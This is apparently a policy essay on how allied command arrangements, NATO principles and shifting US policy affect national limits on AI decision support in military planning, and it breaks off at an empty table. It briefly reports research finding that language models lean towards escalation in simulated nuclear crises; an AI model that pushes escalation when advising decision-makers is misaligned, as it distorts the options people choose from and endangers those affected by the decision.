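# Allied interoperability and national limits on AI decision support

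## How allies share command, and what a national limit on AI advice is

Allied states plan military operations together, share intelligence and place forces under common commanders. Each state also keeps its own laws and rules for its armed forces, and some of those rules now cover artificial intelligence. Armed forces use much of their AI to sort satellite pictures, condense reports and suggest what a commander might do next, rather than to fire weapons. A national limit is a rule that a state sets on its own use of such software. These limits differ among allies. When two allies differ on some point, the one with the tighter limit is the restrictive ally on that point, and the other is the permissive ally. What happens to the tighter limit when the two work together depends a good deal on how alliances make decisions and who commands whom.

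### Who decides and who commands

The North Atlantic Council is the highest political body of NATO, the alliance that North American and Western European states founded in 1949, and every member has a seat on it. The Council does not vote. According to NATO, members consult until they reach a decision acceptable to all, and every committee below the Council follows the same principle. FOI (2024), the Swedish defence research agency, describes the consensus rule as a set of practices that do not appear in the founding treaty. The essay *To Protect the Pledge* explains the "silence procedure", under which members have a fixed time to object to a proposal, and an ally that stays silent has agreed to it.

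Because NATO decides by consensus, a majority of allies cannot make a member adopt a limit on AI advice or drop one it already has, and any single member can stop NATO from adopting a common limit. Consensus governs what NATO does in its own name. Each member decides how its own analysts use software at home, unless it agrees otherwise.

Military command works on a similar footing. States lend most of the forces that NATO commanders use, and they lend them on terms. In NATO's *AJP-01*, the alliance's senior doctrine publication, full command means authority over every aspect of operations and administration, and it exists only within a national service. No NATO commander holds it over another state's troops. A state normally hands over one of two lesser authorities:

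- Operational command allows the allied commander to assign missions, deploy units and reassign forces.
- Operational control allows the commander to direct forces to specific missions, usually within limits of function, time or place. The commander may not split a unit and employ its parts separately.

NATO's *AJP-3*, the doctrine for conducting operations, sets out how states transfer authority over their forces. The Council issues a directive, or the states concerned make a specific arrangement, and each state then transfers authority to the Supreme Allied Commander Europe on its own conditions. He passes authority down to subordinate headquarters, and no one can pass on more than he or she received. The troops and staff officers a state lends stay under its full command, so they answer to both an allied and a national chain of command.

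Restrictions come from the national chain. A national caveat is a state's limit on what its forces may do under allied command. NATO accepts that states will issue caveats to comply with domestic law, international obligations and policy, and insists only that contingents tell allied commanders early. For example, some members' self-defence rules do not allow soldiers to use deadly force to protect property, so a commander may have to choose other troops to guard a depot. Unlike a caveat, which is set in advance, a red card is a national representative's power to refuse their state's part in a particular allied action.

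Some joint operations run outside NATO. The American doctrine for multinational operations, *JP 3-16*, describes coalitions as ad hoc arrangements that states usually form for a single purpose and a limited time. Many have a lead nation, which supplies the commander, the headquarters and most of the staff, and will probably dictate the language and staff procedures. It also takes responsibility for the command and information systems, which today would include any AI in them. The other participants fill some staff posts and keep their own units intact. Multinational Force-Iraq worked this way under an American-led headquarters.

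The contrast between NATO and lead-nation coalitions has exceptions. *JP 3-16* reports that the NATO-led force in Afghanistan rotated its command among participants until February 2007, had American commanders from then on, and came to look much like a lead-nation force. Some coalitions also have more than one leader. Britain and France together command the Multinational Force-Ukraine, according to Forces News' *The French connection*. The Week's *‘Coalition of the willing’ to hold first military exercise* (2026) reports that the British defence ministry stresses that the force has no connection to NATO. A restrictive ally in such a force has no Council in which to block a common procedure, so it must rely on the terms on which it joined and its freedom to leave.

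### Advice and weapons

An AI decision support system is software that uses AI to help people make decisions by gathering, sorting or summarising information, or by suggesting options. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, distinguish between describing (filtering information and flagging what matters), predicting (for example, where enemy troops will move) and prescribing (recommending an optimal course of action or a list of targets). One system may do any or all of these.

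An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without human intervention once someone has switched it on. If it mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision support system causes harm only when a person believes the output and acts on it. The need for human action is a safeguard, but its strength depends on whether the person is in a position to doubt the machine. Blanchard and Bruun point to automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated output over one's own judgement, which can turn the human into a passive approver.

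A single piece of equipment can also fall into either category. The American Patriot air defence missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target the system has found, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages by itself. Its classification depends on the setting and the orders of the day.

The distinction matters for national limits because states wrote many of their rules with weapons in mind. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Defense Department Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomy in weapons, does not cover systems that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank courses of action. A state can therefore have strict rules on autonomous weapons and none on AI advice. They think the directive omits these systems because of a mistaken belief that such systems leave human judgement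 intact.

### One assessment, from sensor to minister

Suppose a NATO member reports troops massing across its border. Another ally's satellite photographs a rail yard, and AI software marks forty vehicles as tank transporters before anyone has looked at the picture.

The marked image goes to an intelligence analyst, who also has intercepted radio traffic and social media posts from people living nearby. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe systems that combine these kinds of material and attach confidence levels and sourcing to the result. A large language model, the kind of AI that produces text, can translate the intercepts, condense the posts and draft the judgement that an attack is likely within days. The analyst edits the draft and signs it off. Nobody can tell from the finished report whether she went back to the intercepts or read only the summary.

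At an allied headquarters, staff combine her report with others, only some of which involved AI, and work out what the alliance could do. Software may now rank courses of action, match units to tasks or plan the supplies. NATO's operational command bought Palantir's Maven Smart System NATO for this kind of work in 2025. When new intelligence arrives, the staff can ask for new options and get them almost immediately.

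Reports then reach the minister's office from two sources. Some come through the Council, where NATO members can raise any threat to their security under Article 4 of the treaty, and others come from the minister's own intelligence service. Officials condense both into a page or two, which the minister reads before deciding. They may again use a language model, which would then be summarising text that another model had already summarised.

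People still make every decision in this chain, but the software has narrowed the facts and options from which they choose. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that this framing is the real influence of such systems. The direction of that influence matters in a crisis. They cite research on simulated nuclear crises in which leading language models leaned markedly towards escalation under time pressure.

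It is less certain how much of this already happens at the top of the chain than at the bottom. In mid-2025 Blanchard and Bruun judged that AI support for setting the overall aims of a campaign was probably still more a hope than an established practice, although wargames that use AI might shape those aims indirectly. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in a later memo, describe the Pentagon as moving from experiments to widespread operational use, with the language model Claude reportedly part of the American Maven system. Their evidence concerns commanders and targeting staff, and does not show that cabinets rely on such systems.

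### The kinds of national limit

States can restrict AI advice in several ways. Most of the examples here are British because Britain has published the directive that binds its defence staff, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). The ministry calls this its principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly. The directive explicitly covers decision support, including software that develops courses of action.

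A state may ban a use of AI outright, however good the software. In the directive, Britain's ministry instead declines to list acceptable and unacceptable systems because, it says, compliance depends on how a system does something and not on what it does. The directive does require staff to take an operational system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, and to keep it out until someone at the right level has reviewed it. This requirement suspends a system rather than banning a use, so a state that wanted to ban AI-generated target lists, for example, would have to write a much blunter rule.

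**Required human checks.** For every agreed use of a system, British staff must set out where humans are involved and who is ultimately accountable. The amount of involvement varies with the context. Where a system gives "advice" to an operator, staff should also identify other sources of information, so that they can gauge how far the AI is swaying the decision. The directive uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice, so staff are not required to identify these other sources.

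The Ministry of Defence requires clear performance targets for AI in its operating context. Before the AI is used, staff must show that it meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. If the AI replaces human judgement or older software, they must consider whether the earlier performance targets are still acceptable. An ethical risk rating then determines who approves the project. The organisation concerned approves projects with minor risks, while those with the most serious risks go to one of the department's most senior civil servants or, in exceptional cases, to ministers.

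**Supplier and data restrictions.** A state may bar a company's products or keep certain data away from AI. Danish law may restrict data in this way. In *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, Trabucco and Larsen (2025) advise Denmark to examine whether its defence law needs amending so that decision support systems can use civilian data and services in war and other extraordinary situations. This suggests that the law does not plainly allow such use now. Their research is independent, and the Danish government's funding of the series it appeared in does not mean that the government has adopted the advice. The British directive requires a security analysis that covers the supply chain, which is a much weaker restriction than barring a supplier.

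**Legal review.** British project teams must seek legal advice at the start of an AI project and again at any relevant stage. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets a stricter procedure, which requires states to check that new weapons, means and methods of warfare are lawful. Trabucco and Larsen treat whether this requirement covers software that only advises as an open legal question. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the United States to require such reviews for decision support.

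A British labelling rule fits none of these kinds but may matter more to allies than any of them. Staff must state clearly on any document, image or other product that AI was used to make it. For high-risk products, the person who owns the risk of the resulting decision should also be able to find out how the AI was developed, used and tested. The label restricts nobody, but it gives the next reader a reason to ask questions.

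The directive's requirements are somewhat flexible. The ministry describes much of the directive as an aiming point because many of the supporting tools are still in development, and teams that cannot comply with a requirement may tailor it if they assess and manage the extra risk. Common office assistants fall outside the directive where the risk from the resulting material is low. Someone therefore has to distinguish between an official's use of an assistant to shorten a routine note, which is probably exempt, and use of the same tool on a warning of war, which should not be.

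The British directive binds defence staff, but it does not limit how far a cabinet may rely on AI-made assessments when deciding whether to fight, or require ministers to seek a second source. Under the directive, ministers approve the riskiest projects and receive assurances about the rest. The Danish recommendations do not extend above commanders. Several national limits may still have applied to a British minister's briefing before it reached the minister.

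### Three senses of interoperability

Interoperability is the ability of different states' forces and systems to exchange information and act together. NATO doctrine divides it into a technical dimension (hardware, software, equipment), a procedural one (doctrine, terminology, regulations) and a human one (trust, language, training). Law is not one of these dimensions, although NATO acknowledges in the same doctrine that members may have different human rights obligations and may interpret similar treaties differently. Lawyers use the term legal interoperability for managing differences in allies' legal duties so that they can operate together without any of them breaking its own rules.

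When people say that allies must be interoperable in AI, they may mean it in any of these senses, which have very different requirements. Which of them, if any, requires allies to have the same national limits?

National limits on AI advice mostly do not affect technical interoperability. Two headquarters can exchange a report over one network regardless of what each state forbids its analysts to do. The exceptions are practical. A British label showing that AI helped to make a report stays with it only if the shared format has a place for the label, and a human check that one ally requires may be awkward to add to software that all allies run with the same settings.

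Legal interoperability exists to manage differences between allies, so it cannot require them to have identical limits. It does require them to know one another's limits, which is harder for AI advice than for the use of force. A commander can see that a contingent has stayed out of a raid, but cannot tell from a finished intelligence report whether its author was free to use a language model or whether anyone checked the model's output. The author may also be working in their own country, under national command, where no caveat on deployed forces would apply.

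A demand for sameness looks most plausible in procedural interoperability, because allies have to work to a shared timetable. If one ally's staff look for a second source before acting on an AI recommendation and another's do not, they can follow a common procedure only if it allows enough time for the slower staff. But NATO doctrine advises commanders that acting quickly is often less risky than waiting for more information. A restrictive ally could therefore keep all its limits on paper but have too little time to observe them.

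## The case that alliances pull members towards the least restrictive partner

The levelling-down view holds that restrictive allies who work closely with a more permissive partner tend to drift towards the practice of the most permissive one, until their own limits survive only on paper. By then the limits have lost much of their purpose. The view is persuasive partly because nobody has to demand the change. It rests on several separate pressures, any of which could cause this drift alone.

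### Four pressures on a national limit

The simplest pressure is delay. Suppose the software at an allied headquarters produces a new assessment every hour, and one ally's rules require an analyst to find a second source before its staff may act. If each search takes ninety minutes and only one analyst does them, the delay grows through the day. The eighth assessment arrives seven hours after the first and clears five hours later. The chief of staff can avoid this queue without challenging the ally's law, because a contingent without the rule can take the work. The restrictive ally's limit then stays in force but applies to very little of the work, and its officers can see that a looser rule would bring the work back.

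The problem is sharper when allies share weapons. Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, considers two allies that operate one kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, but have different national thresholds for permitting a lethal action. Oktenli argues that NATO has standardised the machines without settling the authority under which they act, and wants each state to declare its threshold in machine-readable form before allies field a shared system. If allies have not settled whose threshold governs, the looser one has an advantage because it lets an action go ahead while the other ally is still deciding.

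Joint procedures can build in that advantage. Under American doctrine, the lead nation of a coalition is expected to dictate much of the staff procedure, and American staff are getting used to a very fast pace. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an article from the Washington news outlet NOTUS, relays reports that the language model Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. Officers who have planned at that pace will write short time limits into a joint procedure because those are what they know. Once everyone has trained on the procedure, an ally that wants more time would have to ask all the others to retrain. NATO's consensus rule would let that ally object in committee, but a headquarters' daily routine may never come before a committee.

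An ally may also give way because it fears losing its place in joint planning and intelligence sharing. Staff who are absent when colleagues draft the options cannot shape them, and a government that receives less intelligence is less informed in a crisis. Governments can feel this fear even if the leading power makes no threat, because they remember what happened to others, such as New Zealand after it barred nuclear-armed ships in the 1980s. *Separable, not Separate* (Lucas, Thomson and Vimont, 2026) describes European governments as also wrestling with the possibility that the United States will disengage from NATO. A defence minister with that worry may not want to risk goodwill in Washington over a national rule on AI software.

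Some of the pressure comes from the ally's own officials. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that any American discussion of military AI policy has to include what adversaries are doing. An official in an allied capital who wants the software can make the same argument about the United States, saying that their country's closest ally already works this way and that its assessments will reach them whatever they forbid their own analysts to do. Such an official can also cite warnings that allies are drifting apart. GLOBSEC US Foundation's *AI and Allied Defence* calls "unmanaged decoupling" of NATO and European Union approaches the greatest risk, because it could undermine allied readiness in a crisis. The paper is about keeping the two organisations' work compatible, but an official could easily turn its warning into a case against one country's limit.

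### How far the United States has moved

This matters mainly if an influential ally is also more permissive than the rest. The United States has moved in that direction since mid-2025. The German Marshall Fund's *From Divergence to Cooperation* reports that the US AI Action Plan of July 2025 said the armed forces must "aggressively adopt" AI. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the Pentagon's AI strategy, a memorandum that encouraged "becoming an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components", as quoted by NOTUS.

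Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had barred the military from using its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of American citizens. On 27 February the Pentagon rejected those limits. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the decision as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. According to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, the United States had by then also refused to sign a joint declaration on military AI, as had China, Israel and Russia.

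The fullest statement of the new policy is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. It directs the military and intelligence agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to give their staff access to the most advanced commercial models without delay. It gave them 120 days to revise their purchasing so that new models from several suppliers reach users quickly. Through contracts or other means, the agencies must ensure that no company can block or degrade a system American forces depend on, or materially alter one without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they may grant waivers of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026),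 a law firm's note to clients, interprets the requirement to end contracts as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

Memorandum 11 rescinds National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed in October 2024. The older memorandum's framework banned certain uses of AI, identified high-impact uses for extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. EPIC, an American privacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum offers no such framework. This may be the most important change for allies, because a government can easily compare a list of banned uses with its own. The gap may be partly temporary, since Memorandum 11 orders a policy on the governance of AI in national security systems, with a classified annex, within 90 days and standard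 testing methods within 120. Because the annex is classified, most allies might never see some of the replacement rules.

Much accountability remains on paper. Commanders and agency heads are still responsible "at every level of command" for ensuring that their organisations respect the privacy and civil liberties of Americans and do not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance. AI must also be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and operate within the law. *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the fact sheet the White House issued with the memorandum, presents all this as a policy of responsible use. Several of these requirements resemble NATO's principles of responsible use, but the published text has no counterpart to the principle of explainability and traceability, the one a foreign reader of an American assessment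 would most need. The duties it places on commanders also mainly protect Americans from their own government, and do not directly address a commander who relies too heavily on a machine's advice.

Memorandum 11 mentions allies once, where it directs the Secretary of State to develop a strategy for engaging "allies and partners" about threats from foreign AI and for sharing American findings with them where appropriate. It also uses the word "interoperability" once, in reference to AI systems across the American national security agencies. The memorandum does not require restrictive allies to loosen their limits, but it also does not assure them that they can keep those limits and still work with American forces as before.

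Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first. That fairly describes its priorities, but the Pentagon denies that it has given up human control. A defence official told NOTUS that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of an AI tool. Congress may also write safeguards into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), would require human supervision of the systems it covers, a means of stopping them, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The same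 draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so its sponsors clearly see safeguards and rapid adoption as compatible. If enacted, such provisions would give allies a firmer American minimum than a policy that a president can replace by signing a new one.

### Directive 3000.09

Memorandum 11 also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, and ordered a review every year after that. Ash Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version in 2012, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the January 2023 revision kept the rule that anyone who authorises or operates such weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war. The directive also requires "appropriate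 levels of human judgment". The Arms Control Association points out that this phrase has lacked a clear definition.

The update was still pending on 24 July 2026, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for a modest revision of the directive's terms. The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and there seems to have been no news of a finished text by early December. The Pentagon may have issued one quietly, but the January 2023 version appears to be the latest public one.

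On 30 September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the services. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's initial operating capability. According to the memo, if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

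The Pentagon's existing directive does not cover AI advice, so even a much looser version might change little there. Loosening it could matter more if the Pentagon also widened its scope. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating a kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, and a definition that broad could cover software that now counts as advice. CSIS also observes that the directive has never before had a fixed revision cycle. An ally that matches its rules to the American ones may now have to review them every year.

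### How the gap looks from Europe

According to *Europeanising NATO*, a November 2026 brief by the Estonian defence research centre ICDS (2026), allies on both sides of the Atlantic had begun to agree on common principles for adopting AI responsibly before these changes. Europeans assumed that American policy, and the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States, would continue to comply with those principles. ICDS judges that the second Trump administration has "cast aside many of the concerns that underpinned NATO's AI Strategy". It sees a cultural gap between Washington, which puts speed first and rejects regulatory constraints, and Europeans, who want to know how to integrate AI safely, transparently and accountably.

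The brief is good evidence that the leading ally and its European partners have moved apart, but weaker evidence that the partners will follow, since the gap would also widen if they stood still. ICDS wants European allies to build an entire European AI industry so that they can use military AI without the United States. If they succeeded, they would have less to lose from exclusion and more freedom to keep their limits. But ICDS also calls on them to accelerate "coherent and safe" deployment, and a government rushing to deploy AI may loosen a limit even if no ally has asked it to.

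### What exclusion costs

Invented numbers can illustrate how the fear of exclusion affects an ally's choice. An ally values its safeguard at 3 and would lose 10 if it were excluded from joint planning or intelligence. If it keeps the safeguard alone, it faces a 0.6 chance of exclusion. The expected loss is 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is more than the safeguard is worth, so the ally drops it. If several allies keep the same safeguard and the leading power is less willing to exclude them all, the chance of exclusion might fall to 0.2. The expected loss would then be 2, and the ally would keep the safeguard. With these values, it does so whenever the chance of exclusion is below 3 ÷ 10, or 0.3.

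This version assumes an ally that gives up its limit is safe from exclusion. But the leading power could still exclude it for some other reason or withdraw from the alliance's work altogether. The decision therefore depends on how much the limit adds to that risk. If the ally faces a 0.6 chance of exclusion with the limit and 0.4 without it, the limit adds only 0.2, and even a lone ally should keep it.

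| Situation | Chance of exclusion that the limit adds | Expected cost | Value of the safeguard | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally holds the limit alone | 0.6 | 6 | 3 | Drop it |
| Break-even point | 0.3 | 3 | 3 | Either |
| Several allies hold together | 0.2 | 2 | 3 | Keep it |
| Ally is alone, with a 0.4 risk even if it gives way | 0.2 | 2 | 3 | Keep it |

The last row complicates the point about nervous European governments. A minister who thinks American support is shaky but can be saved has a reason to give way, while one who expects the United States to pull back regardless gains little by doing so.

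In the model, levelling down could also happen among allies that all want to keep their limits. Each keeps its limit if it expects the others to keep theirs, and drops it if it expects to be alone, so all keeping their limits and all dropping them are both stable outcomes. The group is also fragile, because with the safeguard worth 3 and the expected cost at 2, each ally is only 1 better off keeping its limit with the others than dropping it. Any reward worth more than 1, perhaps a senior post in the headquarters or early access to a new system, would tempt a member to drop its limit, which would probably raise the risk for those that kept theirs.

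This result depends on the ally valuing its limit at 3, and that estimate may be unstable. If AI has already shaped most of the intelligence an ally receives from others, a check on its own analysts may protect it less. At a value of 1, the ally would drop the limit even with the group's support.

### Races to the bottom and to the top

Lawyers and political scientists have argued over similar pressures between neighbouring governments for half a century. William Cary, a former head of the American securities regulator, accused Delaware in *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974) of leading a "race for the bottom". Delaware earned fees from companies that incorporated there, so it had reason to write rules that managers liked, and other states had to match them or lose the business. In the levelling-down argument, tasks and staff posts, like companies, go where there are the fewest checks, and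 the other contingents have to decide whether to compete.

Ralph Winter replied in *State Law, Shareholder Protection, and the Theory of the Corporation* (1977) that investors would pay less for shares in companies with poor legal protection. Managers would then want good rules, and competition among states could raise standards. This argument depends on investors being able to tell good rules from bad. The commander or minister who reads an assessment made with AI is in the investor's position, but usually cannot tell whether an analyst checked the model's work. An ally that checks carefully might earn a reputation that attracts work, but only if its partners can see the difference. This is a good reason for labels like the ones Britain requires on material made with AI.

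One large market can also pull standards up. David Vogel, in *Trading Up* (1995), called this the California effect, after the state's strict exhaust standards. Car makers wanted to sell in California, so they built cars to its rules and then had less reason to resist the same rules elsewhere. Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2020) similarly argues that companies often follow European Union rules worldwide when separate versions of a product would cost too much. NATO's largest buyer of military software is the United States, which is now loosening its rules. The European Union cannot easily offset that influence, because its AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

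A car must meet California's stricter standard to be legal there, and the same car is also legal in Texas. Similarly, American forces could lawfully use software that lets a headquarters require a second source, and leave that feature switched off. A permissive leader therefore does not simply reverse the California effect, but it mostly removes a supplier's incentive to build the feature. How much that matters depends on how far other allies rely on the same supplier.

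### Where the argument is open to doubt

The queue at the imaginary headquarters disappears if the restrictive ally sends a second analyst. Two analysts, taking turns, would clear each assessment ninety minutes after it arrived. Delay therefore depends partly on staffing, and an ally willing to pay for its safeguard can often keep up. Ninety minutes would still be too long for an air defence crew, but a council of ministers deciding over several days whether to send troops could easily accept it. Other limits, such as a labelling requirement or a ban on one supplier, need not slow a joint decision.

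A permissive ally may also have reasons to want a slower partner. Early in the war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was listed in their data as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. NOTUS's account of the strike does not establish that AI caused the mistake. But a second, independent source can expose stale data, whether a person or an AI made the first assessment. A headquarters that routes work around a partner with slower checks also loses that chance to catch errors.

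The published text of Memorandum 11 does not make allies' access to American planning or intelligence depend on their AI rules. The United States also has reason not to exclude allies, because it needs things from them. In a June letter to Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, warned that a rushed update to Directive 3000.09 could lead to accidents that harm allied troops or civilians in host countries, and that those countries might then restrict American access, basing or overflight. He asked what would prevent friendly fire caused by the recommendations of AI decision support systems, and whether Washington had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory. These are one senator's concerns and not the administration's policy, but the leverage they describe is real. Excluding an ally with an important air base can harm both sides, which in the model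 would lower the chance of exclusion even for a state acting alone. The levelling-down view applies much better to a small contributor with no such asset.

The argument from officials at home is the hardest to test, because an official can cite allied practice to justify a change they already wanted. Pressures other than alliances also push governments towards looser limits. *Navigating the AI frontier*, an article on NATO and the war in Ukraine, argues that strong regulation of military AI is unlikely, especially through formal organisations such as NATO. Two of its reasons are the blurred border between civilian and military technology and the weaponisation of civilian life. Both would affect a European government even if it had no permissive ally. If a European government relaxed its rules next year, the war in Ukraine might explain the decision better than its work with allies in a joint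 headquarters.

The most useful evidence for the levelling-down view would be a case of an ally loosening a limit on AI because its partners pressed it to, or because it feared what they would do. American documents cannot provide such a case, since they record what the United States has decided for itself. A convincing case would include the original limit, a later text that relaxed it, and some evidence of the reasons, such as a minister's testimony to parliament. Governments keep much of this material secret. Levelling down would be even harder to document if the rule stayed in force but overworked staff stopped observing it. Without a documented case, the view is a well-reasoned prediction, and it is strongest for a small ally that acts alone, depends heavily on American intelligence and has a limit that takes time to follow.

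## The case that common NATO standards can hold a shared minimum

A small ally is less exposed if its partners have promised to keep the same safeguard. Supporters of common NATO standards think such promises can last because allies need to trust one another's systems. A commander who sends troops somewhere based on another state's AI-assisted report wants to know that someone tested the software. Without that assurance, allies will hesitate to use each other's work, which also hurts the permissive ally. A common minimum, meaning a safeguard that every ally keeps even if some add further limits, would therefore help allies work together.

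The Washington think tank CEPA made this argument before NATO had any AI principles. Engineers who build a military system must decide how to label its data, which data to use and what counts as an acceptable result. Their answers depend on what their government has told them about human control and accountability. If each government decides alone, one ally may field a system that another cannot use, and at worst the two may be unable to operate together at all. CEPA wanted NATO to agree on ethical principles first and then base standardisation agreements and training on them.

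Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, also argued that an ally that sets stricter standards for its own AI may contribute less to a joint operation, and that its partners may feel it has left the danger to them. Her study is unusually relevant to AI advice because it leaves autonomous weapons aside and concentrates on software for intelligence, command and mission support. She found more agreement than disagreement among the allies she examined. But the United States was then the only country to have adopted ethical principles for defence AI, and she expected it to lead the others. The Estonian centre ICDS likewise judges that NATO's cohesion on AI depended on American leadership. The argument dates from a time when the strongest ally was also the main author of safeguards.

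### The six principles, applied to a warning of war

NATO's first AI strategy, adopted in 2021, commits the alliance and its members to six principles of responsible use, which it calls a "baseline" for allies. The principles apply to all types of AI, including software that only advises. They would cover a language model that an ally used to draft a warning about troops massing across a border, and another program that ranked the alliance's possible responses.

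Lawfulness means following national and international law "as applicable". The drafting model could use only material that the state may lawfully collect and process, and someone would have to make sure the options on the ranked list were legal. Because the principle refers back to national law, it adds few new obligations, even for permissive allies, and lets restrictive allies keep their own rules.

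Under NATO's principle of responsibility and accountability, allies must use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and a human must clearly be responsible. This is simple enough when one analyst signs one report, but harder when an official in the minister's office has a second model condense the report, drops a caveat without noticing and passes the result upwards. A strict ally would want a named person to answer for each stage, while a less strict one might accept a single signature from someone who had read only the final page.

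The requirement for explainability and traceability would probably change a crisis assessment most. A system must be "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through its sources and review procedures. The drafting model might have to link each factual claim to the intercept or photograph behind it. The ranking program would have to show its assumptions, such as how heavily it weighed speed against the risk of provoking the other side. Asking a language model to explain its answer is a poor substitute for source links, which a reader can check, because the explanation may not match how the model reached the answer.

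The reliability principle requires "explicit, well-defined use cases", and testing within those uses for as long as the system is in service. This is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. An ally that tested one on supply reports could not rely on those results when using it to warn of war, and would have to retest whenever the supplier changed the model. Wars are also rare, so there are few real cases to test warnings against.

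Governability covers the ability to notice unintended behaviour and to disengage or deactivate the system. Deactivation stops a weapon, but it does not affect the assessments a drafting model has already produced. To govern such a model, an ally would need a record of which reports contained its output, a way to warn their readers, and staff who could still do the work by hand.

The bias mitigation principle requires allies to take active steps against unintended bias. The strategy mainly gives examples such as gender and ethnicity, which matter a great deal in software that identifies people. In a crisis assessment, the worse bias may be a tendency towards escalation, which researchers have found in language models in simulated nuclear crises, or towards giving more weight to sources in one language than in another. The principle is worded broadly enough to cover both, but an ally could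 easily comply in good faith without testing for either.

The main objection is that the principles set no thresholds and each state interprets them for itself. The strategy calls for "appropriate" understanding without specifying how much, and it lets allies verify their systems at NATO level, national level or both. One ally could require a source for every sentence of a warning, another could accept a general description of how the model works, and both could report that they had followed the principle. NATO also states that the principles do not affect or supersede existing national obligations and commitments.

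The objection is right about the text, but the principles may still do some good. They give an ally's officials an agreed list of questions to put to a partner, which is easier than coming up with their own complaint. Formally repealing the principles would also require consensus within NATO, whereas a US president could rescind the American AI framework alone. An ally is more likely to interpret the principles loosely than to try to change them.

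### Turning principles into requirements

Supporters of common standards have a stronger reply: shared tests and conditions of purchase can supply the missing thresholds. Allies might agree, for example, that no drafting model may go into service until it has passed a common test of whether it invents troop movements. To be 95% confident that a model makes this error in fewer than 1% of assessments, they would need it to complete about 300 representative test cases without making the error once. A small ally could hardly write 300 realistic crisis scenarios on its own, so it has a practical reason to share the work. The results would still depend on how well the scenarios represent real crises.

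Conditions of purchase would help enforce the shared minimum. A defence ministry can refuse to accept software until the supplier produces the required test results, and if several ministries use the same clause, the supplier can satisfy them all with one product. Large markets sometimes raise standards, and a common clause would partly restore that effect. The effect would be weaker without the United States, NATO's largest buyer.

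Herzog and Kunertova (2024) write in *NATO and Emerging Technologies* that NATO has a reputation for setting the technical and operational standards that keep allied forces interoperable. They also report a belief among experts in Brussels that members who invest in military technology will shape its responsible use. They consider NATO's policy papers a useful start, but say that the hard work is just beginning and that members' very different levels of investment complicate common standards.

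NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, set up in 2022, is meant to develop common standards. Each member nominates one expert. According to NATO's description of the board, one of its main products will be a certification standard for responsible AI. As a process standard, it would govern how a team builds and checks a system but would not necessarily set a maximum error rate. NATO's own bodies must comply with the standard "once issued", while member states may choose whether to adopt the board's tools.

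NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) reports that the board began writing the standard on 7 February 2023 and was due to finish it by the end of that year. NATO does not seem to have announced its completion. It may have finished the standard without publicity, but a certificate would do little to build trust if suppliers and allied analysts had never heard of it.

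Two other documents extend the plan. In its 2022 autonomy implementation plan, NATO calls the principles a "common baseline" for trustworthiness and interoperability, applies them to autonomous systems that use AI, and leaves the practical detail to the review board. NATO revised its AI strategy in 2024, after generative AI had become widely available, and kept all six principles. The revised strategy's desired outcomes include "a growing range" of standards and assessment templates, and the main elements of an alliance-wide testing system. The testing would draw on centres affiliated with DIANA, NATO's programme for encouraging defence start-ups.

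| Commitment | Progress by early December 2026 | Who must comply | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
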